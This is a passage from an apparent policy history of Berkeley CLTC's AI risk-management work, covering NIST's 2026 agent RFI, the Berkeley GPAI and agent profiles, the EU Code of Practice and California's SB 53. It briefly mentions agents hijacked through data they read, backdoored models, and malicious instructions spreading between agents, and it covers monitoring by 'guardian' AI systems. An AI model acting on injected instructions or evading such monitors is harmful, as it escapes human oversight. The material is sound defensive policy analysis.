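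The most recent request concerned AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little or no human supervision. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* appeared on January 8, 2026, under docket number NIST-2025-0035, with a deadline of March 9. It had 24 questions, nine of them marked as priorities for people short of time. NIST asked about agents that attackers hijack through data the agents read, models with hidden backdoors, and models that cause harm without any tampering because they pursue the wrong objective. The Berkeley researchers had raised that last problem in September 2022, when they suggested that the Playbook prompt developers to ask what "perverse" behavior an objective might encourage. By 2026 it was a standard concern in the field, so its inclusion in NIST's request is little evidence of their influence.

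No CLTC filing on agents has turned up, though the subject fits the center's work on cybersecurity and AI. The docket on regulations.gov would show whether CLTC filed one, because NIST committed to posting all relevant comments there unchanged.

NIST has since published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help people share information and promote standards. Because agreement was so broad, any one commenter would struggle to show that its letter had made a difference, even if it got everything it asked for.

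Incident reporting also came up again. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while acting with permission. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, modeled on the one for ordinary software. The Berkeley researchers had suggested adapting the same kind of security procedures for AI in 2021, more than four years earlier.

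## From comments to usable guidance, state law and EU rules

The Berkeley researchers had told NIST that a model with no single intended use needs a deeper risk assessment than an ordinary product. NIST's AI RMF has little guidance on how to do one, so they wrote their own, the Berkeley Profile. It adapts the framework to general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many purposes, including ones the developers didn't plan.

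The first version came out in 2023. Version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025, and its authors posted it to the preprint server arXiv that June. Cleaveland is not among the eight authors, six of whom worked in the AI Security Initiative. They expected to update the Profile yearly, and CITRIS, in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, announced version 1.1 as the "first annual update". No second update was found almost two years after version 1.1 came out.

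### What the Profile adds to NIST's framework

The Profile is mainly for the handful of companies that build the largest models. Barrett and colleagues return to their three groups from 2022. The Profile applies in full to large general-purpose models and in part to applications built on them, while small stand-alone systems don't need it. It also applies in full to open-source projects and research models. The same is true of models that a company keeps for its own staff, since anyone with access could misuse them.

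NIST divides its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into numbered subcategories. The Profile follows the same order, adding excerpts from NIST's companion guides and guidance specific to general-purpose models. It has no such guidance for Map 1.4, on a system's business value, but a lot for Govern 2.1, because several companies may share responsibility for one model. The Profile assigns each risk to whoever has the best information and means to deal with it. For example, the company that trained the model should test it for dangerous abilities, while a company that builds a medical app on it should assess the risks of that use.

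The guidance runs to nearly 60 pages, so it lists nine steps as a minimum. One of them, setting limits on unacceptable risk, draws on all four functions.

### Setting a limit before building the model

Suppose a company plans to train a model that may be good at breaking into computers. Under Govern 1.3, the company defines tiers of risk, sets the requirements the model must meet before release, and plans how to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable.

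Under Map 1.5, the company sets the limit, which can be a number, a description or both. The limit should rule out any model with a "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic harm that the company hasn't adequately reduced. In this example, the limit might be that the model must not enable an unskilled user to take over a hospital's network. Because large models can develop unpredicted abilities, the guidance suggests a margin of safety. The company might therefore stop earlier, when the model can do only part of such an attack.

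Under Measure 1.1, the company uses red teams, people who deliberately try to make a model do harm, to find out how close the model is to the limit. If the company can't measure a risk reliably, it should record it in a risk register and come back to it (Measure 3.2). Under Manage 1.1, managers check the results against the limit before each major stage or investment. Checking before a big training run lets them cancel a dangerous model before paying to train it.

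The weak point is the word "substantial", which has no numerical threshold. NIST had left each organization to choose its own limit. Barrett and colleagues add that the limit should also reflect what society broadly regards as unacceptable, but because the guidance is voluntary, nobody outside the organization decides whether it does.

The wording is also inconsistent. Map 1.5 covers "significant, severe, or catastrophic" outcomes, but Manage 1.1, the final check, repeats the instruction and mentions only catastrophic ones. A manager who works from Manage 1.1 could approve a model that Map 1.5 rules out. The difference may just be left over from an earlier draft, but it matters because the limit takes effect at the final check.

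### Testing the Profile on released models

Barrett, Newman and colleagues tested the first version on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were already on the market. As they explained in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023), they rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" when they couldn't find enough information. They concluded that the exercise helps to illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. For version 1.1, they repeated it on newer models and published the results separately.

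They acknowledged that they had only public information and were applying the guidance after the fact, as outsiders. Relying on public information is a serious limitation because the ratings then partly measure how much a company publishes. A company with a strict but secret risk limit would look worse than one that published a loose limit.

The test is also a little circular. The guidance is based partly on what leading companies already did, including OpenAI's published list of ways to misuse GPT-2 and DeepMind's work on risks from its language models. Two of the four models in the test came from OpenAI and from Google, which owns DeepMind. A better test would follow one developer that used the Profile from planning to release and record which decisions the Profile changed.

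Outside assessments give a clearer picture of industry practice. In July 2025, CSET cited recent reviews in which acceptable risk thresholds were "almost universally undefined". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers evidence up to November 8 of that year, found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The Institute is a campaigning group and might be expected to grade harshly, but CSET's finding points the same way. Two years after the first Profile, companies were mostly not meeting its minimum recommendations.

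### A second profile, for AI agents

Version 1.1 listed AI agents as a topic for later. In February 2026, CLTC published a separate 67-page profile on them by Nada Madkour, Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy and Charlotte Yuan. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the profile in detail.

The new profile has a scale of autonomy from L0, where a person controls everything directly, to L5, where the user only watches. At L4 and L5, it recommends emergency shutdown, full activity logs and tight control over who can grant permissions. It also shifts the focus from the model to the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the other agents it deals with. A red team that tests each agent alone would miss some failures, because one agent can pass on an invented fact that the next treats as true, or a malicious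 instruction can spread between agents like a computer worm.

Some of the remedies create new problems. Full logs can amount to constant surveillance of the people who use an agent, so the authors recommend recording only what safety, security and accountability require. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. For lower-stakes work, the authors suggest that "guardian" AI systems do the first round of monitoring, though someone must then check those systems too.

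They concede that many ways of measuring these risks are still immature, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. It's too early to judge whether anyone will use the profile. The August 2026 paper *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* cites it, so other researchers have noticed it, but the citation doesn't show that any company has.

### The case for making standards mandatory

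The authors never thought that voluntary guidance would be enough. In November 2023, Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman published a policy brief for US and EU policymakers. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* lists its recommendations:

1. Require developers of advanced AI to follow appropriate risk-management standards.
2. Make sure that general-purpose models undergo enough testing before release to find and reduce risks of severe harm.
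3. Provide enough oversight, and penalties for developers that don't comply.

Barrett and colleagues made the argument in their Tech Policy Press article that December. Companies had begun testing their models and signing voluntary commitments, but each did so in its own way, often without a clear basis in established risk management. Such commitments also depend on the executives who support them. OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive, which Barrett and colleagues took as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are. They wanted the standards to include criteria for unacceptable risk, so that companies would not be left to decide entirely for themselves which risks were unacceptable.

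They had an interest in the outcome, since they were writing a standard while asking for standards to become compulsory. They didn't ask lawmakers to adopt theirs, which they called "one small part" of what was needed, but they suggest in the Profile that regulators consider it when drafting binding rules.

The main objections come from debates over similar rules, not from critics of the brief. One concern is the cost to small firms. When the EU was drafting its Code of Practice, ACT (2024), an industry group, asked for lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies and for ready-made templates. Barrett and colleagues reply in the Profile that the expensive parts apply only to companies that train large models, and that firms building on those models would face minimal costs. That is plausible, but they give no figures. This distinction also doesn't help a small open-source lab that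 trains its own general-purpose model, because the guidance applies regardless of an organization's size.

Another objection is that a standard written now will soon be wrong. The Profile acknowledges that best practice is at an early stage and relies on continued revision. Keeping it current is hard. Version 1.1, for example, describes the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked the month that version came out. A footnote explains that the text was finished before the revocation. A research center can correct this in the next version, if it publishes one, while a legislature may take years to amend a law.

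The strongest objection is that companies will produce the paperwork and carry on as before. The authors do not appear to have replied to it directly. They do recommend independent audits and want companies to record why they chose one safeguard over another, which would give an inspector something to check. But a company that sets its own limit can pass an honest audit even if that limit is far too loose.

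### CLTC and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, currently defined as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

CLTC's researchers addressed EU policymakers in the 2023 brief, and in their article they criticized member states that wanted to weaken the Act's rules on foundation models. Version 1.1 came with a document that matches the Profile's guidance to the final AI Act, so a developer can use one set of procedures for both. The document doesn't cover the final Code, which appeared six months later.

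No CLTC submission on the Act or the Code was found, and none of the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter named by a speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* was from CLTC. CLTC could still have contributed to the Code without appearing in the public record. More than a thousand stakeholders gave feedback, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, and COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that the drafters promised to keep survey answers confidential.

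The Code has a close counterpart to the Profile's risk limits. The comparison below uses artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and CSET's analysis.

| | Berkeley Profile, Map 1.5 | EU Code, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | Numbers, descriptions or both | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached |
| Safety margin | Suggested, especially for frontier models | Required, with allowance for weak tests and for safeguards that people get around |
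| If the risk is unacceptable | Stop until the company can manage it | Don't proceed. Add safeguards, restrict use or withdraw the model, then reassess |
| Who sees the reasoning | The authors recommend publishing much of it | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries only in some cases |

The Code is stricter on almost every point, but it also lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in requiring companies to define their limits in advance, which makes it harder to loosen them just before a release. The Profile notes that engineers in other fields have long used safety margins, so their presence in the Code is not evidence that its drafters borrowed from Berkeley.

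The third recommendation in the brief matters most in Europe now. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026, and interface's *From Code to Compliance* argues that the Code's success depends on whether the office can build the capacity to use it.

### California's report and SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. They released a draft in March 2025 and took public comments until April 8 (CalMatters, 2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), thanks 24 reviewers of the draft, including Newman and Nonnecke.

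The list doesn't record what any reviewer asked for, and no public comment by CLTC was found. The final report favors whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harm from AI, all similar to what the Berkeley group wanted from NIST in 2021. There is no way to tell whether the two of them influenced any of this, because Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner and 20 others also commented.

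The legislature then passed SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The report's leaders said that the law moved the state toward their principles, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). No CLTC submission or testimony on the bill was found either, but Newman supported it publicly. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, she said that the bill would "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats". She was speaking for herself, not for the university.

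The law has been in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the text of September 5, shortly before the bill passed. The strictest duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to identify them, and comply with it
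- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

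By the standard of the 2023 brief, the law is a partial success at best. It requires companies to manage risk but doesn't prescribe a standard. A company has to explain how it handles catastrophic risks, but in principle it could report doing very little. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties.

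SB 53 does address the problem the authors saw at OpenAI. Once a company has published its framework, a new chief executive can't simply ignore it. The company can still weaken the framework, but has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The EU's rules are more demanding, but SB 53 lets Californians read what the companies have promised.

Publication also makes the Profile's influence easier to check. Under SB 53, each large developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that relies on the Berkeley Profile could mention it in that public description.
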